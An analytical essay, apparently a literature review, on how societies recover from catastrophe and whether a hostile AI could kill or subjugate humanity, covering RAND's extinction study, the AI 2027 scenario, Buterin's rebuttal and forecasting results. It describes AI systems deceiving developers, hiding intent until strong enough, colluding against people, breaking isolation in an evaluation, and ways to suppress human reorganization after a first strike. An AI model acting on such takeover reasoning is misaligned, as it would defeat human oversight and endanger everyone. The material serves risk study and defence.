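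A decade later, the United States came close to testing this when it needed to make more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for refurbished warheads. It had last produced Fogbank in the 1980s, had kept few records, and had let almost all the experienced staff retire or leave. Engineers rebuilt the process from those records, but the new material came out wrong. They eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers hadn't known this either, so they could not have written it down. The programme lost at least a year, even though the country still had money, laboratories and thousands of weapons scientists.

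A skill recovers when surviving practitioners train new ones, so the replacement rate depends on how many practitioners teach. A survivor might learn to plant potatoes in a season, but training a surgeon takes a decade.

### Skills that people stop practising

People can also lose a skill in peacetime by letting a machine do the work. The best-known recent evidence that this happens with AI is a study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths in the bowel, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers looked at 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, and compared those from the three months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after. The share in which a doctor found at least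 one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a margin of uncertainty from 1.6 to 10.5.

The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. Workload is the most troubling alternative explanation, because the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and hurried doctors find less. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have come to expect a prompt and looked less carefully without one, a habit that might disappear as quickly as it formed.

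Randomized trials give firmer evidence about people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils, some of whom had access to a chatbot while they practised mathematics. Pupils given an ordinary version did much better in practice, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% worse than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this. Shen and Tamkin (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one.

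A study of airline pilots suggests that people who rely on automation lose mental skills before manual ones. In 2014 Casner and colleagues put 16 pilots in a simulator and switched off the automation bit by bit. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, even when they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next, and noticing that an instrument had failed.

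None of these studies examined people taking over a hospital or a power station after losing its AI systems, and most measured effects over only a few hours or months. They make it plausible that experienced staff would be rusty but able to do the work. The larger danger is probably a gradual loss of skills across generations. If newcomers learn a job mainly by supervising an AI system, the last people able to do it by hand will eventually retire, leaving no one to teach it. This could happen without any attack, and the profession's output might look excellent until then.

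### Organizations

The world has many millions of companies, hospitals, schools, clubs and congregations. Most can replace a lost member, and people who know one another can found new ones quickly, as Polish teachers did under occupation. Many organizations also do the same job as others nearby, so people in a town that loses one bakery can buy bread at another.

But a growing number of them run on the same software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, hospitals and broadcasters with no other connection stopped working within hours of each other. This common-cause failure was an accident, and it affected fewer than 1% of the world's Windows machines.

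The repair was an example of regrowth. Many of the computers could not start properly, so they could not receive a correction over the internet, and technicians had to go to them one at a time to delete a file. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its software was running again ten days later. Recovery was easier because the fault was known within hours, nobody was interfering, and the technicians could phone each other and look up instructions on machines that still worked.

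Coupling can make organizations fragile even without shared software. Rodriguez cites an experiment in which volunteers played the head of a power company supplying ten cities and chose how much spare capacity to keep. When they could shift power between cities, their companies were 35 times more likely to suffer a total failure, leaving all ten cities short. Sharing saves money because not everyone needs the reserve on the same day, but an attacker that struck everything at once would make everyone need it together.

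### Governments and the US Congress

There are nearly two hundred national governments and many thousands of local ones, but they are poor substitutes for one another. If Peru lost its government, Norway's could not easily take over. Resilience within a country therefore depends mostly on deputies and on rules for filling vacant posts.

How quickly the US Congress could recover from an attack depends on the rules for filling vacant seats, which differ between its two chambers. Under the Constitution, only an election can fill a vacancy in the House of Representatives. For the Senate, the Seventeenth Amendment lets states authorise their governors to appoint a temporary replacement, and about 45 of the 50 do so. If an attack killed every member of both chambers, governors could restore most of the Senate in a few days, while the House would have to wait for elections. The governors are well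 dispersed across 50 state capitals, and each has a line of succession.

One of the aircraft hijacked on 11 September 2001 was probably heading for the Capitol. The Continuity of Government Commission, a private group that two Washington think tanks set up afterwards, warned in 2003 that special elections to the House took about four months on average. It was also concerned about the quorum, which the House defines as a majority of its living members. If an attack killed 430 of the 435 members, three of the five survivors could pass bills. But the House would be unable to act if 218 members were alive but in intensive care, because the other 217 would be one short of a quorum. The commission recommended a constitutional amendment to allow temporary appointments.

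Congress chose faster elections, and a 2005 law requires states to hold special elections within 49 days of the Speaker announcing that more than 100 House seats are vacant, unless a regular election is already close. The House also changed its rules that year to let a smaller number of members form a provisional quorum if the rest failed to appear, although some lawyers doubt that the Constitution permits this. Seven weeks is much better than four months, but Congress might have to authorise a war, vote money or confirm a new vice-president in the weeks after a surprise attack. Appointments would also be easier to make than elections would be to hold, since they require only a living governor rather than polling stations, printed ballots, post and safe streets.

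Nobody has ever sat in the House without winning an election, and defenders of the present rule make a serious argument that people might not obey emergency laws passed by a chamber of appointees when obedience was most needed. In 2004 the House voted 353 to 63 against a constitutional amendment to allow temporary replacements. Representative Derek Kilmer and three colleagues from both parties proposed another in 2024. Under their amendment, each member would give the governor a list of at least five possible successors, and the governor would appoint one to serve until voters could choose. No such amendment has been ratified.

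Eighteen officials stand in the line of succession to the US presidency, but nearly all of them work in Washington, and the list is public. When they gather for major speeches, one of them usually stays away as a "designated survivor". This is a sensible precaution against a single bomb, but it offers little protection against an attacker who can find and strike all eighteen at once.

### Equipment and supply chains

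Equipment ranges from hand tools, which exist in the billions, to factories that are the only ones of their kind. Almost everything beyond the simplest equipment needs electricity. *A living literature review on societal collapse*, a series of articles by Jehn, describes nearly everything in modern life as depending on the grid in some way.

Machines don't reproduce, so replacing one requires other machines, materials and skilled workers. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on its way from power stations to cities, are slow to replace. They can weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers usually build them to order. According to a 2024 report by an infrastructure council that advises the American president, the wait for one was 80 to 210 weeks, even with every factory working. If the factories had no power, customers would first have to find another way to supply it.

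Specialisation increases how much must survive for regrowth to begin. Rodriguez gives the example of a chip manufacturer that makes each component in a different plant, so that losing any one plant stops all production. If each of $k$ plants independently survives an attack with probability $s$, the chain still works with probability $s^k$, so adding plants makes it more fragile, the reverse of redundancy. At $s = 0.9$ and $k = 20$, that probability is only 12%, even though 90% of the plants survive on average.

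Firms find new suppliers, and armies and shopkeepers improvise. People can cook on wood, pump water by hand and repair a tractor with parts from another. These substitutes are a form of degeneracy and would keep many people alive, but they would not restore chip production, antibiotics or the artificial fertilizer on which current harvests depend.

### The balance in each layer

The last column of this table is a judgement. The other columns summarise the evidence above and in earlier sections. The times are rough and assume that nobody is still attacking.

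| Layer | Copies | Shared inputs | How replacements arise | Time needed | Main kind of resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 8.2 billion, widely dispersed | Food, water, a tolerable climate | Births | Twenty years for an adult, centuries to regain numbers | Both, and strong |
| Skills | Hundreds of millions of farmers, sometimes dozens of specialists | Teachers, practice, working equipment | Learning from those who know | A season to a decade for a person, decades for a profession | Regrowth for common skills, little of either for rare ones |
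| Organizations | Many millions | Electricity, communications, payments, common software | Recruitment and new foundations | Weeks to a few years | Both, weakened by shared software |
| Governments | Nearly 200 national, many thousands of local | Communications, accepted rules, public obedience | Succession, appointment, election | Days to months | Regrowth |
| Equipment | Billions of simple tools, few or single specialised plants | Electricity, fuel, parts, experts | Other machines and suppliers | Days to several years, longer if the makers are gone | Redundancy for simple things, little of either at the top |

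Humanity as a species has a strong capacity to regrow. This is the firmest of these judgements, because people have repeatedly rebuilt populations and villages from small remnants without outside technology. Industrial civilization has relied on redundancy rather than regeneration. When part of it fails, the parts that still work supply the spares, experts and electricity for the repair, and nobody has ever had to restart the whole from nothing.

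Governments are the hardest layer to judge. A government with good succession rules can fill every post in days, but the new officials can govern only if people hear from them and obey. After a very large attack there would probably be many local governments and, for some time, few national ones.

### What stockpiles, refuges and training would add

Stockpiles add spare copies. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a Norwegian mountain in the Arctic, holds duplicates of more than a million seed samples from gene banks around the world. When war cut researchers off from their gene bank near Aleppo, they withdrew their duplicates in 2015, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and returned fresh seed two years later. This worked because people still knew how to grow the plants. Spare transformers, medicines and fuel would be similarly useful, and would give slower kinds of recovery time to work.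 But stockpiles are expensive to keep, many stored goods spoil, and a warehouse is an easy target.

An archive of knowledge is partly a copy and partly a means of regrowth. *Irrecoverable collapse* points out that engineers have worked on storing data for very long periods, for example in quartz glass or dehydrated DNA, but hardly anyone has studied how people with little technology and a changed language would read it. Fogbank also suggests that an archive can't include knowledge its authors didn't realise they had.

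A refuge protects a small group from which a population can regrow. In 2015 the philosopher Karim Jebari proposed isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges with people living in them all the time. He drew on engineering, where a designer who cannot foresee every accident adds a barrier that works against many of them. A permanently occupied refuge would also need no warning. Captive breeding has done something similar for animals. Smith and colleagues found seven species that had once survived only in human care and whose populations now range from 340 to more than 6,000.

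Nick Beckstead was more doubtful about refuges in the same year. He argued that a refuge changes the outcome only if a disaster spares the people inside but kills everyone outside or leaves them unable to recover. Most disasters would leave too many survivors for the refuge to matter, and a few would destroy the refuge as well. Submarines, government bunkers and remote communities already provide some of the same protection at no extra cost. This is a good argument about asteroids and pandemics, but an attacker that tried to find everyone might strengthen the case for refuges, because so few people would otherwise be left. That would be true only if the attacker failed to find the refuges.

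Manual fallback and training add regenerative capacity more directly. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The utilities had intact equipment and staff who remembered how to run it without the control system. A more automated utility might have had no manual switches and no staff who could operate them.

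Keeping such skills alive requires continual spending on extra staff and exercises. A hospital that makes its doctors work without AI one day a week may also miss some cancers on that day, if the AI improves detection. Practising on old cases or in simulators would avoid this harm to patients, but it is unclear how well that maintains a skill. The expense is certain and immediate while the benefit is remote, so competing firms will probably do too little to maintain these skills unless regulators require it.

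Secrecy is a greater problem for refuges and stockpiles than for training. For about thirty years the US government kept a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia, until *The Washington Post* revealed it in 1992. An attacker that could read contracts, delivery records, messages and aerial photographs would find such a site much more easily than a journalist could, and each resupply or rehearsal would give it another chance. Keeping records of a refuge off all computers would help, but would make the refuge harder to build and test. If a million people have learned to run a water plant, purify well water or deliver a baby without electricity, the attacker gains little by knowing that they exist, because it would still have to find them.

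## Scenario studies of whether an AI attack could reach everyone

An attacker that wanted to prevent any recovery would have to find the farmers, islanders and submarine crews who could rebuild the population. Nobody can test whether an AI system could do that, so researchers write step-by-step scenarios of an attack and look for the point where it would fail. They mostly agree that reaching everyone would be extremely hard with today's tools, but they disagree about how much time, machinery and human help a future attacker would have before it struck.

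### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the three, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear war, disease or climate change. They assessed whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and counted an attack that left a million people alive as a failure.

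Nuclear weapons were the easiest to dismiss. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Disease was harder to rule out. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave far more than the few thousand who, in Vermeer's view, could eventually revive the species. Rodriguez thought recovery would probably take more survivors, so RAND set the attacker a harder task than she would have. But the team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood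 what was happening, and the AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them by other means.

In the climate scenario, ordinary warming would still leave some places habitable, such as areas near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team calculated that enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Dispersal would not protect people, because everyone depends on the same climate. Like the radiation in the flatworm experiment, the heat would reach everyone without the attacker having to find them. The attacker's difficulty would be organizing production on an industrial scale without international monitors noticing.

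The team concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but that it could not rule it out. An AI would need four capabilities, and lacking any one of them would make it fail:

- an objective to cause extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
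- the ability to carry on without people to support it

The last item on the list matters most for regrowth. Vermeer argues that even after society had started to collapse, the AI would have to take further action to kill the survivors. It would have to search for them after the people who ran its power stations and repaired its machines had died. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments on both sides of the debate over AI risk, cites a sceptic who finds this dependence on people reassuring. The sceptic argues that superintelligence will probably arrive before AI can sustain itself without human infrastructure, so some people would outlive the AI if civilization collapsed.

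That is a good reason to doubt an attack by an AI that still depends on people, but it gives little reason to doubt one by an AI that can already run its own power supply, or that understands the problem and waits until it can.

RAND's requirement of an objective is more debatable. Vermeer says none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) groups scenarios in which all or almost all people die according to whether states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself or nobody intended the killing. The two views conflict less than they seem to. Hunting down isolated survivors takes a purpose, so an unintended extinction would have to come from something that reached everybody without a search, such as damage to the climate or the food supply. An AI could also do such damage while pursuing a goal other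 than extinction.

The Existential Risk Observatory objected to RAND's emphasis on the difficulty of the task. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that an AI that had already taken control would be in no hurry, because people would be unlikely ever to regain it. If so, the attacker could take decades over the search. But this argument depends on whether an AI could take and keep control, which the next section covers.

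Vermeer does not think the results justify halting AI development. He recommends measures such as reducing the number of nuclear weapons, limiting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic monitoring, which would also help against other threats. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study found AI unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present, though it could still cause great devastation if people gave it that aim, enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

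### An attacker that waits until it expects to win

The best-known case that a superhuman AI would kill everyone is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's core claim is that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. Such an AI would have no reason to start a fair fight, so it would seem useful and harmless while it was weak and strike only when it expected no effective response.

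If this is right, RAND's list is much less reassuring. An AI that lacked one of the capabilities would have reason to delay its attack, so people could not count on it attacking too early and failing. An AI that could not run a power station would cooperate with the people who could, quite possibly while helping them automate the job. It might also use a method that RAND never considered, just as a strong chess player wins with moves that a weaker one didn't foresee.

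The comparison with chess has limits. Even a grandmaster can lose from a bad enough position. Chess players can also see the whole board, with every piece already on it. An attacker, however clever, needs sensors, vehicles and fuel in the right place to find a family on a remote island. Intelligence could help it acquire these, but acquiring them takes time and leaves traces that people might notice.

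Waiting has risks for the AI too. Its developers may be about to retrain it or replace it with a model that has different goals, in which case a poor chance now could be better than none later. It may also misjudge its chances and attack too early. People have started many wars they would have done better to postpone or avoid, and nobody knows whether an AI would be wiser. A premature attack could do terrible harm and still fail, and the survivors would then have clear evidence of the danger and a strong motive to stop further AI development.

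Good behaviour is hard to interpret under this theory. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a hostile AI that was strong enough to win to hold off if it thought its position would be even better next year. It would then behave the same way as an AI that doesn't want to attack, which is the obvious explanation for such restraint. Observers would need another way to tell the two apart, such as inspecting what goes on inside the system, which researchers can do only in part. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a critical review of the book, treats the argument as dependent on matters that nobody has settled.

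### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe a patient attacker in much more detail. Their scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and wrote two endings. In the "race" ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using a model called Agent-4 despite signs that it is deceiving its developers. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

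By the end of 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but it holds back because people could probably still switch it off. Instead it gives officials excellent advice and wins more autonomy, mostly by following the rules. The scenario does not require superhuman persuasion, and says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In 2028 Agent-5 and its Chinese rival, which is also misaligned, agree to support each other's interests against people. A joint successor, Consensus-1, eventually replaces both.

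Consensus-1 attacks in mid-2030, after spending about three months covering open land with factories and solar panels. By then, people are an obstacle to further building. Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that infect almost everyone unnoticed, then kill most of them within hours. Drones hunt down the few survivors in bunkers and on submarines.

*AI 2027* includes the follow-up that RAND considered necessary. By the time of the attack, the AI has its own robots and factories and no longer needs the people it kills. It also has a motive to go after remote communities, because it wants the land. The hunt for survivors is the least developed part of the scenario. It takes up half a sentence, with no estimate of how many people survive the first day, how many drones the search requires or how long it lasts. Submarines are designed to be hard to find at sea, and people in many remote places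 would have time to hide, so the search might be the hardest part of the attack.

The authors acknowledge that the scenario is speculative, comparing themselves to someone trying to predict the moves of a much better chess player, and say they are not particularly attached to it. When they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Their forecasts through 2026 are based on trends in computing power and test results, while those for later years are largely guesses about how one development would lead to another.

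The attack in the scenario also depends on 400,000 copies of Agent-5 that share a memory and act almost as a single mind. There is some evidence that real AI agents can coordinate on a much smaller scale. METR, which tests advanced AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that July, during an evaluation in which they should have been isolated from one another. That is an alarming failure of control, but the agents broke into the computers of one company, which disclosed the attack within days. A comprehensive attack would also require them to find and harm people, keep their own electricity on and survive a counterattack.

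### Whether the defenders would have advanced AI too

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the *AI 2027* scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. By 2029 in the scenario, medicine has cured cancer and ageing, and Buterin thinks a world that can do this could also protect itself much better against disease. His objection sets aside the scenario's dates, which most critics think are too early, and the question of whether superintelligent AI is dangerous by default.

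He suggests cleaner indoor air, sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He roughly estimates that the air measures would cut transmission by a factor of 4, early warning by a further factor of 3, and better immunity by another 1.5. He thinks the combined factor of 18 would be enough to stop even measles from spreading. Constant monitoring for new pathogens would also make it difficult to infect most of the world unnoticed. He adds that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings.

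The three factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that people install everything almost everywhere. But a defence doesn't have to be universal to prevent extinction. If it protected one person in a thousand, more than eight million people would survive the disease, and the attacker would have to search for far more survivors. Drones could still kill them. Buterin admits that his medical defences don't protect against drones, though he expects drones to be easier to defend against symmetrically and unable to deliver a sudden, clean victory.

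He also argues that a defence need not be very good to succeed, because the likelihood of even partial failure might deter a powerful AI from attacking. This is plausible for an AI that has a lot to lose and faces people who could retaliate. Deterrence would be much weaker if the AI already controlled the armies and police, as it does in *AI 2027*.

Buterin acknowledges that his case has three preconditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. The leading AI must also be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody prepares. All three conditions guard against common-cause failure. A hundred national defence systems built by one supplier could all fail together, so Buterin prefers locally developed and open-source technology. He also expects cybersecurity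 to favour defenders eventually, because developers with very capable AI could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. He concedes that many experts are less optimistic. Part of his evidence is a trend in software errors that he took from an AI research tool.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo accepts that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, provided that a rival company had an aligned AI to organize it. He doubts that there would be one, because he expects power to be too concentrated by then and thinks that even a six-month lead would probably be decisive. He also thinks that making an AI trustworthy would slow a company down by more than three months, so the trustworthy AI would tend to be behind. Buterin's plan to give everyone a personal AI loyal to them also fails, since in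 the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late.

Kokotajlo concedes that a real conflict would probably be much messier than the one in the scenario, which he and his co-authors simplified partly to keep it short. He still thinks people would lose, because the AI would be more skilled and in a stronger position. He agrees that more time would help defenders, and he shares Buterin's worry about relying on a single dominant AI.

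This table compares the two accounts with RAND's four requirements.

| RAND's requirement | How the AI meets it in *AI 2027* | How people might prevent it, in Buterin's account |
|---|---|---|
| An objective to cause extinction | It seeks power and resources, and people get in its way | A risk of failure might deter it |
| Control of physical systems | Officials give it autonomy, and it builds factories and robots | Local authorities keep control of security |
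| Persuasion and concealment | More than two years of good advice and ordinary lobbying | Personal AI systems check what people hear |
| Carrying on without people | Its factories and solar panels no longer need human workers | No direct answer |

In the LessWrong discussion, Abram Demski added that the defensive technology in *AI 2027* would come from AI, and that the best AIs are all allied against people. They could fail to invent a crucial defence or produce a poor version of it. Having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their systems with similar methods on similar data. In engineering terms, the defending AIs would be redundant copies with a shared weakness. Lukas Finnveden, in the same discussion, thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

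Tom Davidson was more hopeful. Equipping the world with factories and robots takes years, so he thought a defender six months behind might still have time to respond. He also proposed a way to catch an AI that withholds defences. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising ones and ask human experts for their own list. A good idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be a warning sign. Kokotajlo replied that people would argue endlessly over which omissions were suspicious. Davidson himself doubted that the company would put in the effort.

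Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI can be expected to keep pace with dangerous AI, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before such cases appeared. His example suggests that people may not deploy a technology in time even when it exists, though one case doesn't show that defences always come late. This matters for Buterin's defences, which would have to be in millions of buildings before an attack.

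### The argument from logistics in a forecasting tournament

The idea that people are too scattered for an attack to kill everyone also featured heavily in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions, mainly about geopolitics) and 89 experts worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, so an attack today would have to kill about 99.99994% of people to meet the definition.

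Several teams wrote that reaching everyone would be extremely difficult even for a superintelligent and hostile AI. One noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples who need nothing from the outside world. Another argument was that remote villagers would pose so little threat to an AI that it would have little reason to search for them. That reasoning is sound for an AI that only wants to avoid being switched off, but not for the one in *AI 2027*, which wants the land they live on.

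The forecasters nevertheless gave AI a higher chance of causing extinction than any other threat they considered. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this may be because an AI, unlike a virus or a nuclear winter, can hunt down survivors. The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%. In a later survey of some of the participants, superforecasters raised their estimate from about 0.2% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070.

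These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Forecasting closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the participants underestimated the AI progress that followed. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This undermines any forecast that was low because its author expected slow progress, but it doesn't affect arguments based on how hard it is to find people in places like the Sahara. Accuracy on the questions settled so far had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so it can't be used to decide whose forecasts of extinction to trust.

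In April and May 2023, a follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the risk and 11 who were concerned about it, and tried to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that one of the main points dividing them was how hard it would be to kill everyone. They also disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people and how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals. The two groups were closer together when the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction.

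More recent forecasts concern a much smaller disaster. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a different panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. If AI progresses slowly up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figure is 10%. Neither forecast required the panel to consider the search for the last survivors, because a catastrophe could exceed the threshold and still leave more than seven billion people alive.

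### From conditions to probabilities

A scenario can show that an attack is possible in principle, or that a particular method would fall short. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that any argument for AI causing extinction has to explain every step, from the first harmful act through the failure of people to intervene to the failure of survivors to adapt and recover. Evidence for one step does not establish the others. For example, evidence that an AI can break into computers does not show that it can find people on an island. The paper does not estimate the probability of extinction, and it treats permanent loss of human control as a separate outcome with its own chain of causes.

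If an AI had an independent 50% chance of meeting each of RAND's four requirements, it would have about a 6% chance of meeting all four. If the chance were 10% each, the result would be 1 in 10,000. Nobody has evidence that would settle which result is closer to the truth. The requirements are also unlikely to be independent, because an AI that was good at persuading people could talk them into giving it factories and robots. If meeting one requirement always led to meeting the others, the two results would be 50% and 10%.

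Asking people for an overall figure doesn't avoid the problem. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one wording of the question and 1 in 15 million with another. Scenario studies are more reliable guides to what an attacker would need. RAND's study and *AI 2027* started from opposite expectations, but both describe an AI that must be able to keep going without people and deal with survivors after its first strike. Engineers can check how close AI systems are to running power stations, mines and factories unaided. Neither study shows how to calculate how likely an AI is to meet all the conditions, or to attack if it does.

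## Whether an AI could prevent regrowth after a first blow

RAND's extinction study counted an attack that left a million people alive as a failure. An attacker that wanted control could leave billions alive and still succeed, as long as it broke up the governments, armies and other organizations able to resist it and stopped people from forming new ones. It would have to hit far fewer targets than an attacker seeking extinction, but its effort would last longer, because it would have to keep preventing regrowth for as long as anyone might organize against it.

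### Control without killing everyone

The attack would first target leaders and communications. Losing both seems to have silenced Hezbollah's central command for days in 2024, although Israel had hit only a minority of the group's members.

The attacker would then seize shared inputs such as electricity, fuel, payments and telephone networks, and decide who received them. An attacker that wants to rule has good reason to capture these rather than destroy them, because it may need them itself and because people who depend on it for food and light have a reason to obey.

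After a first blow, an AI would have to remove new organizers slightly faster than others replaced them. Human occupiers have often struggled to do this, as the Germans did in Poland. An AI that could read most messages and watch most cameras might find organizers much faster than the Gestapo did. People could avoid this surveillance by going back to couriers and face-to-face meetings, as Hezbollah did, but that would slow their organizing. A remote region might hold out for decades, as the Incas did at Vilcabamba, without threatening the attacker's control elsewhere.

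The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND that an AI in control would have no need to hurry. It also tried to show how few deaths a conquest can require, using the Netherlands as an example. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the country of nine million surrendered, which is roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. The example leaves out the German army, which had invaded four days earlier and could then police the streets. An AI would need robots or human collaborators to do the same. Allied armies also freed the Netherlands within five years, though after a worldwide attack there might be no outside army to do so.

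### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that an AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. He imagines a system that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained one could use the same machines to run an enormous number of copies.

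Karnofsky assumes that training takes about $10^{30}$ basic calculations and that one copy needs about $10^{14}$ a second. The computers used for training could then supply

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds}$$

of work, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run some 300 million copies for a year, the equivalent of 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one. If the running cost were ten times higher than he assumed, there would still be 30 million copies, so the argument survives quite large errors in his inputs.

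Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off the servers, but he expects the AIs to acquire what he calls an "AI headquarters", where they could run servers and factories safe from shutdown. Human allies might own it on paper. Once it was well enough defended, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. He expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions also have warning signs and still break out quickly when people see a chance to win.

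Karnofsky assumes that the AIs cooperate with one another and want to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reasons for other essays. This assumption matters a great deal because many people hope that rival companies' AIs would keep each other in check. If the AIs were not all on the same side, some of those 300 million copies would be working for the defence.

His figure is also a count of minds, and gives little indication of how much physical work the attacker could do. Hundreds of millions of copies could plan, persuade and break into computers, but someone or something would have to guard the power stations. At first the copies would also all run on one company's computers, so a few power cuts could stop most of them. The attacker could regrow from the headquarters after people had shut down everything else. Whether it could set up a headquarters unnoticed is therefore at least as important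 as how many copies it could run.

### Extinction without a hunt for survivors

An AI with secure control might end human life without looking for the last survivors. AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* responds to forecasters who argued that an AI would have no reason to pursue people in remote places. It accepts that the AI might ignore them, but argues that the AI's industry would probably kill them anyway. A superintelligence that nobody could oppose might expand its factories, data centres and power plants exponentially until they covered the land or overheated the planet. Explosions have a limited radius and immunity limits the spread of disease, but this growth would stop only when the AI ran out of matter and energy.

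By a rough calculation, waste heat could quickly become a problem. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI's industry started at our level, doubled every year and ran on nuclear power, its waste heat would equal a tenth of absorbed sunlight after a little over nine years. That would warm the planet by about 6°C, before counting further effects such as melting ice. Solar power would add less heat but take up more land. The assumed growth rate is far higher than any industrial economy has achieved.

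AISafety.info says people could survive if nobody builds a superintelligence, if its developers align or control it, if someone stops the takeover partway, or possibly if it cares about people a little. The last condition might be fairly easy to meet. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, estimates that keeping people alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, or very likely less than a year. Even a faint preference for human survival could outweigh such a short delay, unless the AI was very impatient or was racing against other AIs.

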